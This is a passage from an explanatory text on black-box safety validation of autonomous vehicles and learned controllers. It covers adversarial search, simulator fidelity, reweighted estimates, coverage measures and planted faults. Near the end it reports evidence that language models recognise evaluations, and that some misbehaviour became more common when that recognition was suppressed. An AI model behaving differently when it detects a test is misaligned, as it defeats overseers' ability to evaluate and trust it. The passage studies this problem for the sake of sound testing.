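Many of the disturbances in a violation do not help cause it. Corso and Kochenderfer point out that their baseline, which chose all seven disturbances equally often, regularly added rare ones that were not necessary for the collision.

To remove disturbances that the violation doesn't depend on, the tester replaces one disturbance with "no disturbance" and reruns the simulation. If the violation still occurs, the disturbance stays out. The tester repeats this until removing any one of the remaining disturbances would make the run safe. For long runs, it is quicker to try removing half of the disturbances at once. When disturbances are continuous, such as sensor noise, the tester can also shrink each one towards zero.

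Shortening a run can make its violation appear far more likely. Suppose a run of eight steps contains the false signal, three medium changes of speed, three major ones and one undisturbed step. Its probability is about $10^{-18}$. If only the false signal was needed to cause the violation, the shortened run has a probability of about 0.0008. The tester should therefore repeat the likelihood check after shortening, and group the runs again, because runs that looked different may now be identical.

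The result can depend on which disturbance the tester removes first, since either of two might be enough to cause the violation. Some disturbances also affect each other. The left-turn adversary toggles the turn signal, so removing one toggle reverses both the signal for the rest of the run and the effect of every later toggle. The tester may have to remove toggles in pairs.

### Find out where the fault lies

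A violation can result from a fault in the system under test, the requirement or the simulator. In their survey, Corso and colleagues note that safety requirements generally refer to both the system and its surroundings. For instance, whether the requirement "The test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" is met also depends on what the pedestrians do.

To check whether the system is at fault, the tester changes only the suspected cause, as Dreossi and his co-authors did with AlexNet's camera images. In the false-signal example, the other car moves in exactly the same way in the undisturbed run, but its signal is off and there is no collision, so the self-driving car's reliance on the signal must be responsible.

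The requirement in the left-turn example forbids every collision. A requirement that covered only collisions for which the self-driving car is responsible might excuse this one, because the other driver signalled falsely. Excusing it would be hard to defend, since the other car's speed contradicted its signal. But whether to excuse such collisions is a policy question that simulation can't settle.

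A real driver might brake on seeing the self-driving car pull out, even if the simulated driver does not. More realistic braking would make the collision slightly less severe but would probably not prevent it. Even if the self-driving car had visibly begun its turn at the very start of the run, a driver who took one second to react would be 9 metres from the centre of the intersection before starting to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² would slow the other car only from 20 to 16 m/s by the time it reached the centre.

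These checks show that the fault is in the self-driving car, which relies on the other car's turn signal even when that car is going too fast to turn.

### How realistic the simulator has to be

*Fidelity* is how accurately a simulator reproduces the real system and its surroundings. A driving simulator can be wrong about tyre grip, braking delays, sensor images or how people react. An adversary earns the same reward for exploiting these errors as for exposing a fault in the tested car. If the simulated tyres lose grip too easily at a certain speed, the adversary may learn to bring the car to that speed, and most of the violations it finds may then depend on the error.

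A tester can check for this by varying the simulator's uncertain properties within plausible limits. Suppose the real braking delay is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. If the collision occurs throughout that range, the exact delay does not matter. If it occurs only when the delay exceeds 0.35 seconds, someone should measure the delay on a real car before changing the driving program.

Another option is to repeat the violation in a more detailed simulator, or on a test track with dummy vehicles. Both are expensive, so they can be reserved for confirming violations found in a simpler simulator. Suppose a run takes 1 unit of computing time in the simple simulator and 100 in the detailed one, and a search in either finds a violation every 50 runs. If the detailed simulator confirms 30 per cent of the violations from the simple one, each confirmed violation takes $(50 + 100)/0.3 = 500$ units,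 compared with 5,000 for a search in the detailed simulator alone. But if a detailed run took only 2 units, the figures would be about 173 and 100, and searching in the detailed simulator alone would be faster.

Confirmation removes false violations, but it cannot recover real ones that the low-fidelity simulator cannot produce. These missed violations are the more serious problem because the tester never sees them.

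### Moving between cheap and costly simulators

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, reduce this problem by letting the search move back and forth between simulators. Their method works as follows:

1. The adversary starts in the cheapest simulator. It counts how often it has tried each disturbance in each state and treats the result as known once the count is high enough.
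2. After a number of consecutive steps with known results (ten in their experiment), it moves to a more costly simulator.
3. If it then meets several unknown results in a row, and the cheaper simulator has not explored that area either, it moves back down to explore there.
4. Results from the costly simulator correct the adversary's model of the cheap one. Results from the cheap simulator guide the search in the costly one.
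5. At the end, the program checks every violation in the most costly simulator and discards any that could not happen there.

According to Beard and Baheri, the only earlier safety validation method of this kind passed information from the simulator that needs less compute to the one that needs more, but not back.

The program also changes the reward to discourage repetition. Once the adversary has settled on one run, the program finds the step where the best disturbance has the greatest advantage over the second best, and lowers the reward for that disturbance. The adversary eventually has to look for a different violation, so the tester has fewer near-duplicates to sort out.

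The experiment used a 4 × 4 grid, in which the adversary tried to intercept a program on its way to a goal. The detailed simulator, which took more computation to run, contained puddles, and anything in a puddle had a 20 per cent chance of moving at each step. The simpler simulator left out the effect of the puddles. Across 25 trials, early in the search, the method found up to about six times as many violations per sample as one that used only the detailed simulator. This advantage disappeared once both had converged. The largest change to the reward increased the number of violations by as much as 15 per cent.

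Most of the benefit therefore comes when the tester can run only a few computationally demanding samples, as is usual with a detailed simulator. But the grid has only 256 combinations of positions, and both simulators were simple programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about driving simulators. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their implementation handles only discrete problems and that its planning method limits how large the environment can be.

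The adversary uses values from the faster simulator only where they are close enough to those from the slower one. The experiment allowed a difference of 1,250 when the largest reward was 50, so this condition probably excluded very little. The final check may test only whether each step is possible. A run with three successful moves out of puddles would then pass, although those moves have a combined probability of 0.8 per cent.

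### Simulating less of each run

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), save time by reusing parts of earlier runs. Their method, which they call *meta-planning*, searches for an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, in which the system fails. It builds a tree in which each node is an environment and the run it produced. To extend the tree, it makes a small change to one environment and updates the run with a partial simulation.

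Suppose a car drives for 60 seconds, and the program adds a parked van that comes into the car's view after 40 seconds. The first 40 seconds stay the same, so only the last 20 need simulating, provided the simulator can restart at 40 seconds with the car's hidden memory intact. A change in the light would affect the camera from the start, so all 60 seconds would need simulating again.

Elimelech and colleagues report that meta-planning was better than the alternatives at making a car with a neural-network controller fail to avoid obstacles. Meta-planning always has a complete run to examine, so it can also test requirements that something must eventually happen, such as reaching a destination. A search that builds a run step by step has difficulty with these requirements because an unfinished run that hasn't met one may still do so.

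### Replacing the system with a cheap copy

Sometimes the system under test is the slow part. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured this for a neural network that steers a car along a road. In 50 searches for a violation, run with a standard tool, the network took 78.8 per cent of the computing time and simulating the car took 14.2 per cent.

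Their method, Synthify, replaces the network with a *proxy*, a simple formula that imitates it. The proxy for the steering network is

$$\text{steering} = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272,$$

where $\eta$ is the angle of the car to the road and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The program adjusts the three numbers until the formula's outputs are close to the network's. It then searches for violations with the proxy in place and repeats each one with the real network. If the real system does not fail, the program uses that run to improve the proxy.

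Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with the standard tool, PSY-TaLiRo, on eight control systems. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in three of them. The times for the other five include building the proxy:

| System | PSY-TaLiRo, 50 searches | Synthify, 50 searches | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 286.5 s | 88.2 s | 3.2 |
| Quadcopter | 127.9 s | 46.6 s | 2.7 |
| Self-driving car | 543.4 s | 182.8 s | 3.0 |
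| Platoon of four cars | 1,462.7 s | 80.8 s | 18.1 |
| Oscillator | 295.1 s | 86.5 s | 3.4 |

The paper reports that, on average, Synthify was 5.6 times faster and found a single violation 12.8 times faster. Both averages depend heavily on the platoon and fall to about 3.1 without it. Synthify also succeeded in every search, compared with 54.5 per cent for PSY-TaLiRo across all eight systems. When Shi and colleagues removed the proxy, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7 per cent, so the proxy also accounts for most of that gain.

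A proxy helps only if the system under test takes up much of the computing time. For the self-driving car, a proxy that took no time could make the search at most 4.7 times faster. In a detailed simulator where the tested network used 10 per cent of the time, it could make the search at most 1.1 times faster. The recheck has the same weakness as confirmation in a slow simulator, because if the proxy drives safely where the real network would crash, the search finds no violation to recheck.

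### Describing a class of violations

A recorded violation is a long list of disturbances that may be hard to interpret. Corso and Kochenderfer search instead for a *failure description*, a short formula in signal temporal logic that many failing runs satisfy. For the false signal, it is

$$\Box_{[0,0]}\ \text{signal},$$

which means that the other car toggles its turn signal at time 0. Everything else follows the disturbance model.

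The search starts with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, the program generates several disturbance sequences that satisfy it and runs the simulator on them. A formula scores well if its runs end in a collision and have a high probability. The program keeps the formulas that score well, combines parts of them, makes random changes, and repeats this for 30 generations.

The program turns each formula into the loosest constraints that guarantee it. If a disturbance must happen "eventually", the program picks one time step at random and forces the disturbance there. If it must happen "always", the program forces it at every step in the interval. This avoids drawing sequences from the disturbance model until one satisfies the formula, which would be slow because only one in 1,000 begins with a toggled signal.

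| Other car at the start | Failure description | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 29 m away, 10 m/s | Major speed-up in the first two steps | 96.8% |
| 29 m away, 20 m/s | Signal toggled in the first step | 99.4% |
| 43 m away, 29 m/s | Signal toggled or major slowdown in the first two steps | 16.4% |

A description helps with the likelihood check, because its probability multiplied by its collision rate gives the probability of the whole class. For the major speed-up, that probability is about one in a million, a thousand times lower than for the collision after a false signal. The last description is much less informative, because about five in six of the runs that satisfy it are safe. The collision must also depend on something the formula leaves out.

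Corso and Kochenderfer also applied the method to a pedestrian crossing. One description fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other throughout the run, and every such run ended in a collision. Values this exact describe almost a single path rather than a broad class. They are still revealing because they move the pedestrian less than 15 centimetres over three seconds, which means the car hits someone walking almost normally.

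With thirty generations of 1,000 formulas and ten runs per formula, the method needs 300,000 simulation runs. At 18 seconds per run, as in the CARLA tests described earlier, that would take 1,500 hours. With a slow simulator, it is more practical to shorten and group the violations first and then write the descriptions by hand.

### Retraining on the violations

If the system under test learns from experience, its developers can train it on the violations. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure did this in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) with a neural network that controls a car following another. They first trained the network on random scenarios. Each scenario specified the two cars' initial speeds, the distance between them, and the speed the leading car would try to reach. They then ran three rounds of further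 training. Each time, they searched for dangerous scenarios with 8,192 simulations, added them to a library, and continued training on the library, with the newest scenarios appearing most often.

The paper compares five search methods, with a separate network for each. The searches looked for a short *time to collision*, which is the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed. In new random scenarios, the number of collisions fell after each round of retraining. The paper reports these results as percentages of the number of collisions before retraining, but doesn't give the original counts.

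For a harder test, Dagdanov and colleagues ran new searches against the retrained networks and selected 1,000 scenarios with a time to collision below five seconds.

| Search used for retraining | Collisions in 1,000 dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced scenarios | 328 |
| Random scenarios | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation, which predicts where danger is likely | 137 |
| Cross-entropy | 105 |
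| Adaptive multilevel splitting, which tightens its danger threshold in stages | 27 |

The network retrained on random scenarios serves as a control, because it had just as much extra training. The network retrained on scenarios from adaptive multilevel splitting had 85 per cent fewer collisions than the control, which suggests that the choice of scenarios made a large difference. However, each method appears to have had only one trained network, so part of the difference could be luck.

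A standard rule-based driver had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, although it came closer to the car ahead on average. Every collision in the table was therefore avoidable, and even the best retrained network had faults that a simple set of rules did not.

These remaining collisions are a good reason to search again after retraining. Replaying the old violations would show only whether the system now handles those runs. The system may have learned to recognise them without correcting the underlying fault, and retraining also changes its behaviour in other situations. Reusing the old adversary is only a quick check for old faults, so a new one should train from scratch against the retrained system, preferably alongside a different search method.

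Developers can also keep some groups of violations out of training. In the left-turn example, they could retrain the self-driving car on false signals and then test it with cars that brake suddenly but then drive on. If the self-driving car still pulls out too early, it has learned not to rely on turn signals but hasn't learned to check whether the other car is really giving way.

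## What a search that finds few or no violations shows

When developers repair a system and search it again, the new search may find no violations. What this shows depends on how the tester chose the runs. The tester can calculate a statistical upper limit on the probability of a violation from runs drawn independently from the disturbance model. If an adversary chose the runs, the tester must first reweight them to correct for how they were chosen, and even then the estimate can be far too low with no visible sign of error.

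### Clean runs from the disturbance model

If a system has violation probability $p_0$, the chance that $N$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p_0)^N$. Once this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record rules out $p_0$, and anything higher, at 95 per cent confidence. For $p_0 = 0.001$, that takes

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2,$$

or 2,995 runs. The survey by Corso and colleagues instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of error after $N$ clean runs to

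$$2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

Bringing this below 5 per cent takes about 1.84 million runs.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Clean runs needed, exact formula | Clean runs needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability below 0.01 | 299 | 18,445 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 184 million |

Both formulas are valid, but Hoeffding's requires more runs than necessary. It holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the case where the average fluctuates most, a quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The count of an event that happens once in 1,000 runs fluctuates much less, and the exact formula accounts for this. Making the target ten times stricter multiplies the number of runs needed by about ten with the exact formula and by a hundred with Hoeffding's. After 2,995 clean runs, Hoeffding's limit on the probability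 of error is 1.99, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

A tester who finds a few violations can still claim that the violation probability is below a given bound, but needs more runs to support the claim. Claiming a probability below 0.001 takes about 4,740 runs in total after one violation and about 6,300 after two. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 runs, sees one violation, and then extends the test to 4,742 runs, hoping to see no more. A system with a violation probability of exactly 0.001 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. If the developers repair the fault behind the violation, the tester has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

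The limit on the violation probability is also per run, however long a run is. If a run is one left turn and a car makes 20 a day, a limit of 0.001 allows one collision every 50 days on average.

All of this applies only to the simulator and the disturbance model. If every violating run is at most $k$ times as likely in real traffic as in the disturbance model, the limit for real traffic is $k$ times higher. For short runs, $k$ may be small. But if real disturbances are 10 per cent more likely than modelled at each of 50 steps, $k$ is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, and a claimed limit of 0.001 becomes 0.117. The claim also depends on the simulator being realistic and the requirement being correct.

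### Clean runs from an adversary

In the motorway experiments by Kuutti and colleagues, adversaries caused no collisions with the reinforcement-learning network in 25,000 runs across two of the speed ranges. The exact formula, which would put the violation probability below 0.00012, does not apply to these runs because the adversary chose the leading car's accelerations and there was no disturbance model. An adversary that has learned to repeat a harmless run can produce any number of runs without a collision.

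A valid limit on the violation probability must account for how the adversary chose disturbances. If no disturbance sequence is more than $k$ times as likely under the disturbance model as under the adversary, the true violation probability is at most $k$ times the adversary's. A tester can guarantee this with $k = 10$ by drawing one run in ten from the disturbance model. After $N$ runs without a violation, the limit is then about $10 \times 3/N$. The $0.1N$ runs from the disturbance model would have given the same limit on their own, so the adversary's runs did not lower it.

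Clean runs may still be good evidence in a looser sense. If an adversary usually finds faults of a certain kind, a search in which it finds none is a reason to think that the system has none of that kind. How strong a reason depends on how often the adversary finds such faults when they exist, which we can't learn from the clean runs themselves.

### How a reweighted estimate comes out too low

When the adversary finds violations, importance sampling can estimate the probability of a violation by weighting each one by its likelihood ratio. The estimate most often fails because the adversary never finds some kind of violation.

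Suppose a system can fail in two ways, with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the true violation probability is 0.0005. An adversary has learned to cause only the first, and does so in 5,000 of 10,000 runs. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is $5{,}000 \times 0.0002 / 10{,}000 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of 0.000001. The tester would report a violation probability between 0.000098 and 0.000102, about a fifth of the true value.

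Such an estimate can still be *unbiased*, which means right on average over many repetitions of the test. Suppose the adversary reaches the second kind of violation in one run per million. Each such violation then has a weight of $0.0004/0.000001 = 400$. In 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 runs, no violation of this kind occurs, and the estimate is 0.0001. In the remaining test, one usually occurs, and the estimate jumps to about 0.04, which is 80 times too high. The average is 0.0005, the true probability, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

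The survey recommends looking for large weights or a small *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. These signs reveal that an adversary is bad at producing certain violations only if it occasionally produces them. They do not help here, because every violation in the typical test has the same small weight. Another check is whether the weights of all runs, including safe ones, average 1, as they should. If the adversary misses the second kind of violation entirely, the average is 0.9996, which is too close to 1 to reveal the problem.

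A more useful precaution is to mix in ordinary runs, drawn from the disturbance model. If one run in ten is ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, so the estimate can no longer jump by a factor of hundreds. But the search relies on these ordinary runs to find any kind of violation the adversary has not learned, and 10,000 runs include only 1,000 of them. Those 1,000 have a 33 per cent chance of containing the second kind of violation. A 95 per cent chance would take about 75,000 runs in total.

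### Estimates for learned controllers

Three studies have checked reweighted estimates against large numbers of random runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two kinds of trained controller. One drives a simulated racing car and fails if the car hits a wall. The other keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the humanoid falls. The tester chooses only the starting condition (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), and the rest of the run is partly random.

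A typical humanoid controller fell once in about 110,000 runs, so its runs would give a learner very few falls to train on. Uesato and his co-authors used runs recorded during the controller's training, when it fell more often. They trained a neural network on these runs to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. To search for a failure, the program draws many starting conditions and simulates the one with the highest predicted probability.

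| Median over five controllers | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with predictions | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictions, including training the network | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

To estimate the violation probability, the program samples each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its predicted failure probability. The square root is the best choice because the tester does not control what happens after the start. If one start fails 1 per cent of the time and another 0.01 per cent, the rule favours the first by a factor of 10 rather than 100. Favouring it more strongly would leave too few runs for the safer start, whose rare failures would have very large weights.

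The estimate had to be within a factor of three of the truth in 95 per cent of repetitions. This took 750 runs for the racing car, compared with 11,000 random ones, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These are savings of about 14 and 34 times, much smaller than those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to include every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

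This test is unusually well designed because Uesato and colleagues repeated the estimation many times and checked the results against random testing, rather than relying on each estimate's own reported error. They used 5 million random runs for the racing car and 20 million for the humanoid. But the method was designed for systems that are too reliable for random testing, and testers of those systems cannot make this comparison.

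The method also assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the network underestimates the chance of failure from some starting conditions, a limited number of runs will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those if they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

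A further experiment shows how little we can learn from a clean record. It compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Selecting with the predictions instead gave a controller more than three times as reliable.

### An estimate for a commercial driving system

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested Comma AI's driver-assistance system, OpenPilot, in the CARLA simulator. The system drove on a stretch of motorway with five other cars and varying weather. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a violation if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so violations included some very near misses.

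Their search used adaptive multilevel splitting, which starts with random runs, discards the safest, and replaces them with small variations on the rest. It repeats this with a stricter threshold each time, so that a rare violation becomes a chain of more likely steps. For example, an event with probability 0.0001 might be four steps with probability 0.1 each, all easy to estimate. By their analysis, if a violation's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the relative variance of an estimate from random runs grows by a factor of 10,000, while the relative variance with splitting only doubles.

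The measured gain was smaller. Splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten for the rarest events, but did worse than random testing for events with a probability above about 0.001. Norden and his co-authors then trained a generative model on the violations that splitting had found. Sampling new runs from this model reduced the variance by a factor of about a hundred for times to collision of up to one second, even when random testing was given extra runs to make up for those used in splitting.

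The estimated rate was about one violation in 10,000 runs. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so this is about one violation per 1,250 miles. The comparison figure came from about 160,000 random runs, which would contain only about 16 violations at that rate. It therefore has a standard error of about 25 per cent and could not reveal a modest underestimate.

The figure also does not describe OpenPilot on real roads. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot use radar, and the simulation left out the system that monitors the human driver. Norden and colleagues say that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. They also point out that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic model of human behaviour, and that the number of samples limits how many kinds of violation the splitting method can discover.

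### An estimate with a trained adversary

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to much rarer crashes. They built the disturbance model from recorded driving. In ordinary simulated traffic, one of the driving models they tested crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million runs of 400 metres.

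The adversary lets the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Because reward is sparse, training discards every step where no crash is possible soon and joins up the remaining steps. In a preliminary experiment that only tried to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. A standard PPO learner improved steadily when trained on the remaining steps but made no progress when trained on all the data.

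For estimation, the reward is higher when the weights of the crashes are smaller, because small weights mean a more precise estimate.

| Test | Random runs needed | Runs needed with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
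| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

*Runs needed for a margin of error of 30 per cent*

In the last two tests, a real car drove on an empty track while its software received simulated traffic. The savings in those tests are relative to a calculated figure of 25 million random tests. Nobody drove that many on a track, so there is no independent result to check the estimate against.

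For the 400-metre runs, Feng and colleagues checked the crash rate found with the adversary against ordinary simulation. They simulated 234 million ordinary runs, which at the reported rate contained about 37 crashes, and 3.15 million runs with the adversary, which contained about 10,000. After reweighting, the rate from the adversary's runs agreed with the rate from the ordinary runs. But 37 crashes give a margin of error of about 27 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so the two rates could agree even if the adversary's runs missed a kind of crash that made up a tenth of the total. The researchers also compared the results by type of crash, but this divides the 37 crashes into smaller groups.

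A rising number of violations is not evidence that an estimate is improving. In one version of the method, the adversary collected its training data using its own latest policy. Its crash rate rose during training, but the reweighted estimate came out below the true rate. A policy that rarely produces some kind of crash gathers little data on it, so further training is unlikely to correct the gap. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting all the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

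The network controls only one car at a time, so any other car needed for a crash makes unusual manoeuvres only as often as it normally would. Crashes that need two cars to make unusual manoeuvres at the same moment will therefore be rare in the sample and have large weights. This weakness is not limited to the pair modules for the left turn. The study also varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not conditions such as weather.

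Later work has concentrated on adversaries prepared for one system and used on another. Feng and colleagues found that theirs still reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000 on a second driving model without retraining. However, Yang, Xu and colleagues, including Feng, argue in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) that tests generated with a stand-in for the real system often work badly when the real system behaves differently. Their method corrects its failure predictions as results come in, and draws a fixed share of tests from ordinary conditions so that every failure has some chance of appearing. They say this guarantees complete coverage of the failures, but the guarantee is for a test that continues forever. Finding a failure that the predictions miss takes as long as calculated above for ordinary runs.

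### Measuring coverage

If testers have no disturbance model, or violations are too rare for a statistical claim, they can instead measure how thoroughly the tests cover the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures.

*Dispersion* is the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest one actually run. It is hard to calculate with many disturbances, so testers often average the distances over a grid of points instead. The result depends on the grid. Suppose there are two disturbances, each between 0 and 1, and the tester has tried the four corners of the square. Coverage is 100 per cent on a grid of those four corners, but 44 per cent on a nine-point grid that adds the centre and the middles of the sides, where no tests were run.

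*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread over the space. If half the space contains 80 per cent of the tests, the discrepancy for that half is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The star discrepancy is the largest discrepancy among the regions considered, and coverage is 1 minus the star discrepancy.

Both become almost useless for long runs. Suppose each disturbance is a number between 0 and 1 and the tester wants every possible sequence to be within 0.1 of an actual test at every step. This takes five values per step, so a run of ten steps needs about 10 million tests and a run of 50 steps needs about $10^{35}$. A million tests cover a negligible share of that space however evenly they are spread, so the tester can learn little from a good evenness score about what the tests missed.

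Measuring coverage of the simulated world's states is more practical, because different disturbance sequences can lead to the same state. But many states are unreachable, so a tester who sees coverage stop at 30 per cent cannot tell whether the remaining 70 per cent is impossible or untested. One proposal is to stop when new tests add little coverage, but coverage also stops growing when a search gets stuck.

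These coverage measures also don't account for how the system under test behaves. A search can cover a huge region of harmless variations and still miss a violation that occupies a tiny one. Coverage is most useful for a few features that people can interpret, such as speed, weather and the number of cars, where a gap can show, for example, that the search never tried a wet road at night.

### When finitely many tests can prove a requirement

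If the number of disturbance sequences is finite and the simulation is deterministic, trying every sequence without finding a violation proves that the requirement holds for that simulator, starting position and run length. For ten steps of the left turn with one other car, this would take 282 million runs.

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, showed how to prove a requirement for runs of any length. Their method needs the following assumptions:

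- The system has at most $n$ internal states, and the tester knows $n$.
- It accepts a known, finite set of inputs.
- The same input in the same state always has the same effect.
- The tester can reset the system to its initial state.

The method builds a model of the system from its responses and checks the model against the requirement. If the model violates the requirement, the tester tries the same inputs on the real system. If the real system doesn't fail too, the tester uses the difference to correct the model. If the model satisfies the requirement, the tester runs more tests to look for differences between the model and the system. If these tests rule out every difference possible in a system with $n$ states or fewer, they prove that a system of that size meets the requirement.

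The bound on $n$ is necessary because some systems work like a combination lock. Such a system behaves correctly until it receives one particular sequence of inputs, and any wrong input sends it back to the beginning. With ten possible inputs and seven states, the combination is six inputs long, so there are a million possible combinations. A tester who has left one untried cannot tell a safe system from a lock with that combination, so in the worst case no method can avoid trying them all.

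Suppose the system really has $l$ states and there are $p$ possible inputs. When there is no fault, the largest part of the cost typically grows in proportion to

$$l^3 p^{\,n-l+1}.$$

For a system with five states and four inputs, this is 500 if the tester knows the exact number of states. If the tester knows only that there are at most 10, it is 512,000, and with at most 20, it is about 540 billion. Each extra state the tester cannot rule out multiplies this number by the number of inputs. Without a maximum number of states, the tester can stop at any time but can conclude only that either the system is correct or its faults and internal structure exceed a certain size.

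Peled and colleagues point out that combination locks are extreme cases. For almost all randomly constructed machines, the method finds an existing fault quickly. But engineers do not build systems at random, and proving that there is no fault still takes a lot of testing, even for an ordinary machine.

The method works for small controllers and communication protocols, but a driving system has far too many internal states, since a single stored 32-bit number already allows 4.3 billion. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) adds that outputs may be continuous and noisy. A tester who sees an autonomous system's decisions only through sensors may be unable to tell whether two responses were the same.

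Recent work on black-box checking treats it mainly as a way to find faults. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) write that assuming a known bound on the number of states is typically unrealistic. They tested the method on 77 models of real protocols and controllers. Where the method could learn the full model, checking each intermediate model found violations with 3 per cent of the queries needed to learn the full model first. In a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, it found 96 per cent of the violations of safety requirements, even though it could not always learn the full model. These results are strong for falsification, but they were obtained on simulated copies of the systems, which respond much faster than real ones.

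### Planting known faults

To judge how much a clean search shows, a tester can plant faults and see whether the search finds them. This does not require access to the system's internals, because a small program placed between the system and the simulator can override the system's output under chosen conditions, for example by cancelling its braking.

The planted faults should include some that modules would find difficult:

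| Planted fault in the left turn | What it suggests if the search misses it |
|---|---|
| The car does not brake for a vehicle that has just switched on its signal | The basic search or the violation check does not work |
| The car does not brake for B if A has sped up within the last second | The modules cannot find violations that need two vehicles |
| The same, but A must have sped up three seconds earlier | The search cannot connect an early disturbance with a late violation |
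| The car stops braking for anyone after two false signals | The modules lack information about the past |

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system has a fault that needs two vehicles. A clean result reduces that chance to about 4 per cent if the search finds 90 per cent of planted faults of this kind, but only to about 26 per cent if it finds 20 per cent of them. Because the success rate affects the conclusion this much, the tester should report it separately for each kind of planted fault.

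Planted faults can also test an estimate. If the override causes violations in an otherwise safe part of the simulation with a known probability of 0.0004, the reweighted estimate should rise by about that amount. An adversary that misses this kind of violation will produce almost the same estimate as before.

The people who tune the search should not know what the planted faults are, and the tester needs new faults after each round of tuning. Finding all ten of ten planted faults supports a detection rate of at least 74 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for similar faults, and real faults may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

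### What more runs cannot rule out

**Rare hidden triggers.** A fault may depend on one exact combination of events and give no sign when a run comes close to it. If the trigger is one particular sequence of 12 steps, with seven possible disturbances at each step, the search has to find it among about 14 billion sequences without guidance from robustness. Other triggers cannot occur during the test at all. Peleska (2008) describes the *time-bomb problem*, in which a system behaves properly for an unknown number of cycles and then fails. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days. A million one-minute runs add up to almost two years of driving, but if each begins with a reset, the counter never gets past one minute.

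A clean record applies only to the version tested. Norden and colleagues note that driving systems receive regular updates, and warn that repeating a fixed set of tests leads to overfitting and false confidence. The surroundings also change. Once pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always stop, more of them may step into the road, which would make the disturbance model out of date even if the software hasn't changed.

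**Systems that recognise a test.** All the statistical limits assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars broke this assumption because their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A learned system could also come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, since simulated images and traffic differ from real ones. More runs in the same simulator only make the tester more certain of how the system behaves there.

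There is direct evidence that language models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. An experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) bears more directly on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became moderately more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

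### Whether a tester needs to see inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need to do more than run an AI system and look at its outputs. With access to a model's weights and internal calculations, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, look for hidden behaviour, and retrain the model slightly to see what it can do. They also want auditors to have documents such as descriptions of the training data and the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, they suggest technical and legal safeguards, such as secure facilities where auditors can work without taking the model away.

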